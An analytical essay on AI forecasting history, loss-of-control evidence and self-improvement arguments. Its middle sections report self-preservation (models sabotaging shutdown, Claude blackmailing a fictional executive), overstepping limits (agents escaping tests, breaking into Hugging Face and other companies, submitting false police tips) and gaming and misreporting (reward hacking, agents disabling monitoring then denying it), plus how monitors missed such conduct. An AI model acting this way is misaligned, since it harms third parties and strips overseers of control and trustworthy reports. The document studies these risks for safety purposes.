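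They also tested a joke about the field, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The predictions didn't support it, since only 12 of the 55 they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Their results are a good reason to distrust any single date, but they don't show that new forecasts are too early. The prediction that human-level AI was twenty years away was wrong in 1960, but if people repeat it every year, it will eventually be right. The forecasts from 2010 could look exactly like the failed ones and still come true, because the field had changed.

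The record also contains less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the individual forecasts in a related collection came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists and Kruel's interviewees. He thought the real peak of hype ran from 1956 to 1973, and that later writers had exaggerated some of it. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years, but on the same page he expected people to keep the advantage in work that involved rough terrain, unusual problems or dealing with others face to face.

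Minsky may never have made an even more famous forecast attributed to him. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with average human intelligence would exist within eight years. Minsky denied it and later said the reporter had made it up. The article also misspelled the name of the robot Shakey and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

The earliest survey that Muehlhauser found supports the same conclusion. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists said in 1972 when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. Twenty-seven percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said longer. The median answer therefore fell between 1992 and 2022, which was too early but not wildly so. Among those who also answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others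 called it substantial.

A history of failure is therefore a reason to make a forecast somewhat later and much less certain. I. J. Good's forecasts show why making it somewhat later was wise. In 1962 he guessed that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, so his date had slipped by about sixteen years in eight years.

Armstrong and Sotala drew a more useful distinction between "grind" and insight. People can predict grind, such as making smaller chips, fairly well because it takes a known kind of work and enough money. Insight is harder to predict because it depends on an idea that nobody has had yet. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, which they wrote had been open for so long that it probably wasn't about to be solved.

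### AI at the end of 2026

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Anthropic's model Claude. He released about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Two of the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof of the original hypothesis the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

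Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". Many other open problems were solved around the same time. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025.

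This would have surprised many of the people at the 2011 Oxford conference. Sandberg and Bostrom had asked them for a milestone that would put human-level AI no more than five years away. Half of the 24 written answers mentioned an animal or a young child, such as a rat, a dog, a monkey or a toddler. These respondents pictured AI advancing in the same order as evolution. Instead, AI reached research mathematics before anyone had built a machine that convincingly matched a dog. One respondent named "AI mathematicians as good as the best human mathematicians". On that person's reckoning, human-level AI should arrive by about 2031.

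Software has moved quickly too. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Most of the tasks behind its first estimates had taken people eight hours or less, so METR had to find longer ones, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. It had been about an hour in March 2025. METR also found that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, and

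2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10,

so they grow about tenfold in a year. In early 2026 a LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, had reported the same rate and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. By November it had not.

A 27-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do any job for 27 hours. METR's tasks are mostly software, and a program can mark the answers. Developers can train a model on such tasks by rewarding it automatically for each correct answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check. METR finds that models are also improving on hard-to-score work. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on those that are hard to check.

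Moor's remark about the easy stuff still partly holds. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database in April was a good programmer by any earlier standard, but it guessed what its command would delete instead of checking. Even a language model that is good at number theory cannot lay bricks or turn a patient over in bed.

### Scoring the dates

AI has come closest to meeting Kruel's definition, which required only rough equality with humans, "perhaps unevenly", in science, mathematics, engineering and programming. The case is strong for mathematics and programming. The models METR evaluated usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation. The case is more doubtful for science and engineering, because so much of the work is done in laboratories and on sites. Fair-minded judges could disagree about whether AI met this definition in late 2026, nine years before the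 median 50 percent date, or still has some way to go.

The milestones from AGI-09 have had mixed results. AI models can easily pass an exam for nine-year-olds, so that milestone came before its 50 percent date of 2030. As the respondent quoted earlier foresaw, this did not require a machine with a child's general intelligence. Models can also pass as people in short typed conversations, but when respondents asked about the test, Baum and colleagues told them to imagine one lasting an hour. The Riemann proof is arguably Nobel-quality work, if a proof counts as science and Alpöge's guidance doesn't disqualify it.

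AI has not met the broader definitions, since it cannot substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks and does not carry out most human professions. The six people at Dartmouth who expected machines to simulate all of human intelligence within ten years were wrong. The answer "more than 50 years" cannot be confirmed before 2056, and "never" can be disproved but not confirmed.

The medians can't be scored by how many years they fall from the actual arrival date. If a machine meeting Müller and Bostrom's definition arrived in 2033, their middle respondent would not have been wrong by seven years, because a 50 percent date of 2040 means only that an arrival before 2040 is as likely as one after it. Testing such a claim would require many forecasts by the same person about different events, to check whether about half the events came before the 50 percent dates and a tenth before the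 10 percent dates. Human-level AI will arrive at most once, and having 170 people's opinions doesn't help, because they all concern that one event.

One outcome can still shift a judge's opinion of two forecasters. Sandberg and Bostrom asked their respondents how likely Watson was to win at *Jeopardy!* the following month. Answers ranged from 30 to 90 percent, with a median of 64.5. Watson won. The most confident respondent had given that result three times the probability that the least confident had, so a judge who began evenly divided between them should now favour the more confident one by 75 to 25. The win does not show, however, that 90 percent was the right probability.

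By the same reasoning, the absence of human-level AI so far, on the broader definitions, settles little. If the chance of its arrival rises evenly between Müller and Bostrom's median dates of 2022 and 2040, it was about 19 percent by 2026. Their respondents therefore gave an 81 percent chance that it would not have arrived by now. Someone who said "never" gave that outcome 100 percent, so their forecast has done only slightly better. If human-level AI arrived next year, "never" would be proven wrong, but the respondents' forecast would still be consistent with the result.

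### The disagreement now

Deep learning did not immediately make researchers expect human-level AI sooner. In a 2022 survey listed by AI Impacts, which polled people who had published at major machine-learning conferences, the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2060. That was later than in any of the surveys from 2009 to 2013. A year later, a similar survey with 1,714 respondents put the median date at 2047. AI had improved in between, but the field had no firm method for making these estimates if its median could move thirteen years in a single year.

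The latest estimates are no closer together. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it does so this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Both groups answered in April and May, before most of the year's mathematical results. The LessWrong post on METR's figures said the current rate of progress suggests general AI in about three years.

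Part of this gap again comes from definitions, since AI that outdoes nearly all professionals in *every* desk job is a much harder target than AI that is merely general. The rest depends on whether progress on checkable tasks will carry over to everything else. Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a longer wait, debated this in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast from late November 2026. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 by improving itself. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040, the year that Müller and Bostrom's respondents had picked for an easier target before deep learning took over the field.

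## Whether machines would escape control without being built to

When Omohundro described his chess robot in 2008, nobody had a machine to test the idea on. By 2025 companies were selling agents built from language models, which could run commands, search the web and work for hours without supervision. Researchers could test how these agents responded to an off switch.

### What each side should expect to see

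Hayes thought a machine would have no ambition unless somebody built it in. If he was right, an agent should do the job people give it and let them stop it. Any harm it did should come from a misunderstanding and end once that was cleared up.

Omohundro argued that an ordinary goal would be enough to make a machine escape control. If he was right, this would happen mostly when a rule, a barrier or a shutdown stood between an agent and its task. The agent would sometimes get round the obstacle even when it had good reason to know that it shouldn't, and doing so would help with the task. Agents that planned better would find more ways round.

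Counting accidents won't show which of the two men was right. The deletion of PocketOS's database is consistent with both views, because the agent seems to have misjudged what it was deleting. A better test is to make the limits clear to an agent and then give it a reason to cross them.

### Off switches

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, ran such a test in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave a model a series of easy maths problems and warned it partway through that asking for the next one would shut down its computer. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when the instructions did not mention allowing it, and in 7 of 100 when the researchers asked o3 to allow the shutdown.

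Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind thought ambiguous instructions explained the resistance. The model had been told to finish the problems and warned that the shutdown would prevent this, so it might reasonably have guessed that its user cared more about the problems than about the shutdown. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing, and the resistance disappeared.

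That is good evidence that o3 did not value staying on for its own sake, because if it had, a sentence about priorities would probably not have changed its behaviour. It is weaker evidence against Omohundro's argument. His robot resisted shutdown because being switched off would interrupt its chess, and its goal gave it no reason to accept that. The new sentence gave o3 such a reason, but someone had to think of adding it.

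When the Palisade researchers tried stronger wording on newer models, Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes interfered with shutdown even after an explicit instruction not to. The highest rate of interference in any version of the test was 97 percent. The results varied greatly with the phrasing and with the instruction's position in the prompt. A sceptic can fairly say that a real drive to survive would not be so sensitive to phrasing, but the interference is still a concern for an operator who needs the off switch to work.

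### Blackmail in an invented company

Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. According to The Jerusalem Post, the model resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct in as many as 96 percent of the scenarios tested. Models from other developers behaved similarly. The misconduct stopped when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's.

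The scenario was plainly artificial, since the researchers had planted the affair for the model to find and left it few harmless ways to object. Summerfield and colleagues (2025) criticised this kind of work in *Lessons from a Chimp*. Several of them were at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They compared the work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and often lacked proper controls.

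Claude may have recognised the scenario as staged and played a part, but Anthropic had some evidence against this. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. These figures depend on taking the model's written reasoning at face value, which Anthropic came to regret doing in a different case in 2026.

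Anthropic later traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself, and says it has removed the behaviour from newer models (Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). On this account, the killer-robot stories that AI researchers had complained about for decades became training data. Hayes was right that the drive came from people, but he expected that somebody would have to put it there deliberately, and nobody at Anthropic was trying to. Anthropic's explanation also gives Omohundro little support, because a model that copies a story may not be reasoning from a goal at all.

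Another Anthropic experiment, from November 2025, showed a different way bad behaviour can arise. The researchers taught a model some ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding tasks from Claude's development, where it learned to use them. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model also began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, none of which it had been trained to do. The researchers could prevent most of this by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. They were partly responsible for the cheating, but the untrained sabotage contradicts a strict version of the sceptics' view.

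A later study on Anthropic's alignment blog looked for subtler misconduct. It describes agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person acting on their behalf. In some cases the model pursued a motive of its own, such as protecting another model, against the user's instructions.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. CTech reports that the incident also compromised accounts at four other companies. In August OpenAI said that agents had also broken into its own systems during internal tests, worked together and in some cases tried to hide what they were doing (Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026)). By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents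 misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026).

Anthropic searched its own records and found four incidents in which models attacked real organisations. All four happened during tests of hacking skill, in which a model has to retrieve a secret from a practice network. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but somebody had set up the tests wrongly and left them connected. In September, Anthropic reported that it had widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

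The AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on when it tested Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. At one point it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer (XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)).

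OpenAI and Anthropic put much of the blame on operational mistakes that gave agents access to the internet, and on hard or even impossible tasks that pushed them to cheat (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). This explanation deserves to be taken seriously. If an agent is told to break into a system as part of a test, and the system turns out to be real because of an operator's mistake, the break-in doesn't show that the agent meant to do wrong.

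The sceptics' view fits two of Anthropic's cases fairly well. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that the target was real, though it usually carried on when the researchers reran the episode. Claude Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the two shared a name. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. In this case a misunderstanding caused the harm and correcting it helped, as the sceptics would expect.

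Mythos 5, which was also involved in one of the four incidents, is a harder case. The model kept writing in its reasoning that the systems it was attacking were simulated, when they were real. In July Anthropic accepted that the model believed this and had attacked them for that reason. It withdrew that account in September, after its researchers had restarted the model at various points in the episode and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention real harm, but made little difference to what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the earlier part of the episode, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

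Anthropic called this "biased reasoning" because the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue. The company also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

That comes close to what Omohundro described. Anthropic found no goal beyond the exercise, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to hide anything, so there was no sign of ambition in Hayes's sense. But the model continued an ordinary task past a limit despite good evidence that the limit was there. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, sees OpenAI's cases as early "instrumental convergence", in which agents with different tasks end up seeking the same useful things, such as access and freedom from restrictions. The concealment that OpenAI reported fits this reading better than anything Anthropic found.

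Still, these agents had been instructed to hack and were running without the safety filters that the public versions have. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Newer models also did better in a simulated copy of the incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This counts against the simple prediction that each new model will overstep more than the last.

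But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that they were in a simulation, and this time they were right. They may have become more careful, or better at recognising tests. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about which explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum.

### Overstepping in ordinary work

The two cases OpenAI described on 20 October involved routine programming. In the first, an agent repairing software turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while searching the office chat system, and it applied that instruction to the alerts. In the second, an agent moving a program removed its monitoring to match another version, then told the user that it had not done so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered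 whether to keep the safeguards. OpenAI knew of several other agents that had launched software with the monitoring off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence. That explanation is quite persuasive for the alerts, since the agent could have been following an instruction too literally. The false denial is harder to explain this way, but language models also make false statements about their work when they have nothing to gain. The agents' next actions would be more informative. If an agent removed its monitor and then did something the monitor would have caught, over-persistence would be a poor explanation.

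In October, Anthropic disclosed unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some run by American federal, state and local agencies. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that should have required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on its own web tool (Anthropic, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). The company judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins. In one case, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

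It is harder to say how often agents overstep for ordinary users. According to oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 698 incidents of scheming in more than 180,000 transcripts that people had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026, or about 0.4 percent. The number rose 4.9-fold over the six months. But people tend to post the conversations that surprise them, and more of them were using agents by the end, so neither figure measures how often a typical agent misbehaves. The study does suggest that agents also overstep outside laboratories.

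### METR's review

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that conflicts with what people intend, from "very low" to "low" for February to July 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

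METR examined that judgement in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

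The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Their main reason for calm is the one Levesque and Plaisted gave Kruel in 2011, that the technology is not good enough to be dangerous. This claim is better supported now, because METR and others measure what the models can do. But it is also likely to stop being true sooner, because METR finds that those abilities are growing fast.

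Anthropic's own case depends on similar grounds. In its 2026 *Risk Report*, it argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (dangerous abilities they could use without anyone noticing) and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may notice tests more often than it believes and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. METR (2026) had raised a similar doubt about tests in its March review of the company's report on Claude Opus 4.6.

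### Did people take precautions in time?

Plaisted expected people to worry enough to protect themselves. Uther thought that an off switch was easy to build.

Developers now have much more than an off switch. Anthropic runs a program that monitors models for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*). The company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). OpenAI offers developers a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop it. Because the monitor runs separately from the agent's work, it may stop the agent only after the damage is done. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* also warns that the monitor can miss problems,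 and recommends human approval for actions with serious consequences.

Some of the precautions slowed the companies down. OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model while it strengthened its security, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also told the journalist Alex Heath, in remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces, that the company had paused Astra's training for two weeks and that it was "a good time to slow down". Outside scrutiny has grown too. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the risk from agents inside their own companies, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. On 30 September METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a Senate hearing on "rogue AI" (Painter (2026), *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

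Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied closely. Its new live monitors caught such behaviour reliably. The filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three incidents, and those in its coding product would have blocked two. But a monitor designed to read the model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because it accepted the model's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation. Anthropic also already understood these incidents, so they were an easier test than new ones would be. It had never tested its models before release with an exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and had no permitted solution.

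Most of these safeguards came after the break-ins. CTech reports signs that neither company noticed its incidents as they happened. Reuters reported that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face intrusion only after Hugging Face had contained it and made it public. OpenAI says the Reuters account contained inaccuracies but has not said which ones. OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki, where they reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI chose not to disclose this because it considered the case similar to others it had shared (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*), so outsiders could not take precautions against it.

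Plaisted was right that worry would lead to safeguards, but people worried enough only after some accidents. Uther's off switch works only if someone notices in time that it needs pressing, and according to the published accounts, noticing in time was the hard part. Mowshowitz doesn't accept monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer either, because the agents will get better at escaping while their developers get better at catching them.

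### Small failures and the large one

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* sorts cases into four tiers by how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop them. The lowest tier concerns keeping an agent within the bounds of its task. Agents that subvert routine security or monitoring rank higher, and the top tier covers agents that resist an active human investigation or an attempt to shut them down.

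Agents have now overstepped their tasks, broken into companies and weakened monitoring without anyone asking them to. These are failures of control. After Mythos 5, it is hard to maintain that a machine will overstep its limits only if someone builds it to. The much larger loss of control that the 2009 panel doubted has not happened. OpenAI could pause Astra's training, and Anthropic could cut its models off from the web. METR cautions that it relies mostly on public reports and cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or disclose.

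The absence of a catastrophe provides little evidence about whether machines would try to escape control, because, according to METR, they could not yet have succeeded on a catastrophic scale. Hayes and Omohundro would both have expected no catastrophe from machines this weak.

The sceptics would face strong evidence against their view if an agent in ordinary use understood that people were really trying to stop it, had clear orders to let them, and still kept working around them to finish its job. If people then failed to stop it, and the job mattered, the panel would have been wrong as well.

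Evidence in the sceptics' favour would take longer to collect. It would have to come from a model that independent evaluators agreed could defeat its controls, given many realistic chances to do so. Suppose that the model left the controls alone in n independent trials. Statisticians could then say, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate of failure was below about

3 ÷ n.

A thousand trials without a failure would put the failure rate below 0.3 percent. Agents with a million chances to fail each day could still fail up to 3,000 times daily. Lowering that limit to one failure a day would take three million trials without a failure. The trials would also be informative only if the model believed each situation was real, and it may recognize tests even when researchers try to disguise them.

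## Whether self-improving machines would race ahead

Even three million clean trials would show only that people could control the model tested. If a much more capable successor arrived a month later, the evaluators would have to start again. If machines were designing the successors, the evaluators might never catch up. I. J. Good's 1965 argument gives a reason to expect this.

### From a better machine to an explosion

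Good stated the argument in a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In steps, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

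The first step defines such a machine without asserting that anyone will build one. I. J. Good thought that designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both.

The third step is fairly secure. If people designed the machine and it is far better than they are at design, it should be able to improve on their work. But Good compared the machine with any one person, and thousands of people may have helped design it, so a machine cleverer than each of them might still not outdo them all together.

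The fourth step also needs an assumption about the size of each improvement. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but a machine that can design a better machine might make only a slight improvement, and the next improvement might be harder. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and its first redesign adds 10 points. The table shows what happens if each later gain is half the size of the previous one, the same size, or 50% larger.

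| Each gain compared with the last | Score after 1 redesign | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 110 | 119 | 120 |
| The same | 110 | 150 | 200 |
| One and a half times as large | 110 | 232 | 1,233 |

Step 3 is true in all three rows, but only the last row looks like an explosion. In the first row, the machine improves forever but never gets past 120.

Time matters too. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is

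1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2 years.

Steady gains of 10 points would then add up without limit in under two years, unless the machines ran into a physical obstacle, such as the time it takes to make chips. The shrinking gains in the first row would still stop at 120.

In Good's argument, the gains grow because a better machine is a better designer. But they could also shrink, because designers tend to find the easy improvements first. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't show which effect is stronger.

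### Hayes on learning and self-modification

Alexander Kruel asked researchers how likely a human-level AI with a fast internet connection would be to modify itself into a massively superhuman one within hours, within days and within five years. Pat Hayes answered zero to all three. Tim Finin gave 0.0001 for hours and for days, and 0.01 for five years. Nils Nilsson gave 5, 50 and 90 percent. Their five-year answers ranged from zero to 90 percent, so they can't have been drawing on much shared knowledge.

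Hayes argued that nobody had ever demonstrated self-modification "in any useful sense". Machine learning was common, he wrote, but a program was still the same program after it had learned something. He thought the same was true of people: "When we learn, we get more informed, but not more intelligent".

This was a fair description of the learning programs of 2011. Training one to recognise faces changed its stored numbers but not the procedure that adjusted them, so it did not become a better learner. Kruel also asked Hayes about the theoretical designs that his critics had in mind, such as the Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Hayes replied that he was familiar with the field generally and expected no great leap in practical AI to come from it.

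But Good's argument requires a machine to design another machine, not to alter itself, and being better informed can help with design. A student who learns electronics may be no more intelligent afterwards, but can now build a computer. Similarly, a program that has learned enough about AI research might help to design a program that learns better than it does, and Hayes's distinction does not rule this out.

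His point about demonstrations was true, and it was a good reason to doubt anyone who promised an explosion soon. But it gave little support for an answer of zero, because nobody had built a human-level AI by 2011, so nobody could have seen what one would do with its own design.

David Plaisted had a more practical doubt. He thought the machine would need robots that could build or modify hardware. He supposed it might change its software instead, but the idea seemed far off to him.

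### One machine among many researchers

One of Kruel's anonymous respondents made a stronger objection. Many people of human-level intelligence have worked on AI for a long time, the respondent wrote, and they "haven't added up to even a single human". The respondent argued that a human-level machine would not necessarily have much more luck making itself smarter.

This objection has a small flaw. By the time a human-level machine exists, researchers will have succeeded in building one, so their record will look better than it did in 2011. The objection still holds in a weaker form. If building the machine took 10,000 researchers several decades, one machine as good as a typical researcher would add only a ten-thousandth to their effort, too little to cause a noticeable intelligence explosion.

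Unlike a researcher, though, a program can run on many computers at once. A company with enough computers could run 90,000 copies, which would make the field ten times as large. The copies might also work faster than people, and they would not need years of training. The objection is therefore much weaker against a company with large data centres than against a single machine in a laboratory. This does not settle how much faster a field moves when its workforce grows tenfold, but companies have begun to collect evidence on that question.

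### Nilsson's three numbers

Nilsson expected rapid self-improvement but saw almost no danger of extinction. He gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would be able to do about 80 percent of human jobs at least as well as people, and a 90 percent chance that such a machine would become superhuman within five years. He put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century at 0.01 percent.

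The first two numbers imply that superhuman AI is likely this century:

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

If all the danger comes from superhuman AI, the chance of extinction, given that it arrives, is

0.0001 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 0.00012,

or about 1 in 8,000. If some of the danger comes from lesser machines, the figure is lower still.

These estimates break no rule of probability, since someone can think superhuman machines are both very likely and very safe. One reader of the interviews found the combination odd at the time, and another replied that a machine built to fill orders for paperclips would not have the goal of covering the world in them.

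Nilsson's figure of 1 in 8,000 is open to question because it requires extreme confidence about machines that nobody has seen. He had recommended an essay by Steve Omohundro to Kruel and named Omohundro among the people thinking about these problems. If he gave only a 1 in 100 chance that superhuman machines would escape control in the way Omohundro feared, and only a 1 in 10 chance that everyone would die if they did, the risk would be 1 in 1,000, eight times his own figure.

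Nilsson may not have meant anything so bold. Kruel asked about "massive superhuman intelligence", but Nilsson said he would use his employment test to measure superhuman intelligence too. A machine that does most jobs better than people could put a great many of them out of work without being able to outwit all of humanity. This reading makes his second estimate hard to interpret, since a machine that had already passed the test would have little further to go to count as superhuman. He may have been thinking of a machine that did the jobs better, or did more of them.

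He may also have given 0.01 percent partly because he expected the growing safety effort he recommended to work. He introduced his answers as "maybe hasty!", so the last one is probably better read as "very unlikely" than as a calculated figure.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

Arguments about self-improvement had no measurements behind them until METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use.

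METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The public part of the evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. Anthropic's models had risen on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable choices in the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. To explain the drop, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or that its models may be less finely tuned to the tests than its rivals'.

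A company can also improve its models faster by spending more on computers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used to train models did not explain the change, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of twice. METR thought that other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

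AI has not taken over AI research. METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. But Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", hints that AI might soon be able to.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers make faster progress. METR took no payment and was free to publish its main conclusions. But the public has to trust its judgement on the redacted evidence, and METR's own team had some disagreements about it.

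The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose models of AI progress others often use, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy formally defines dramatic acceleration by two conditions, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI doing the research rather than growth in computing or other inputs.

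In August, Anthropic wrote in the public version of its risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it wrote that exceeding a factor of 2 overall seemed "plausible". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

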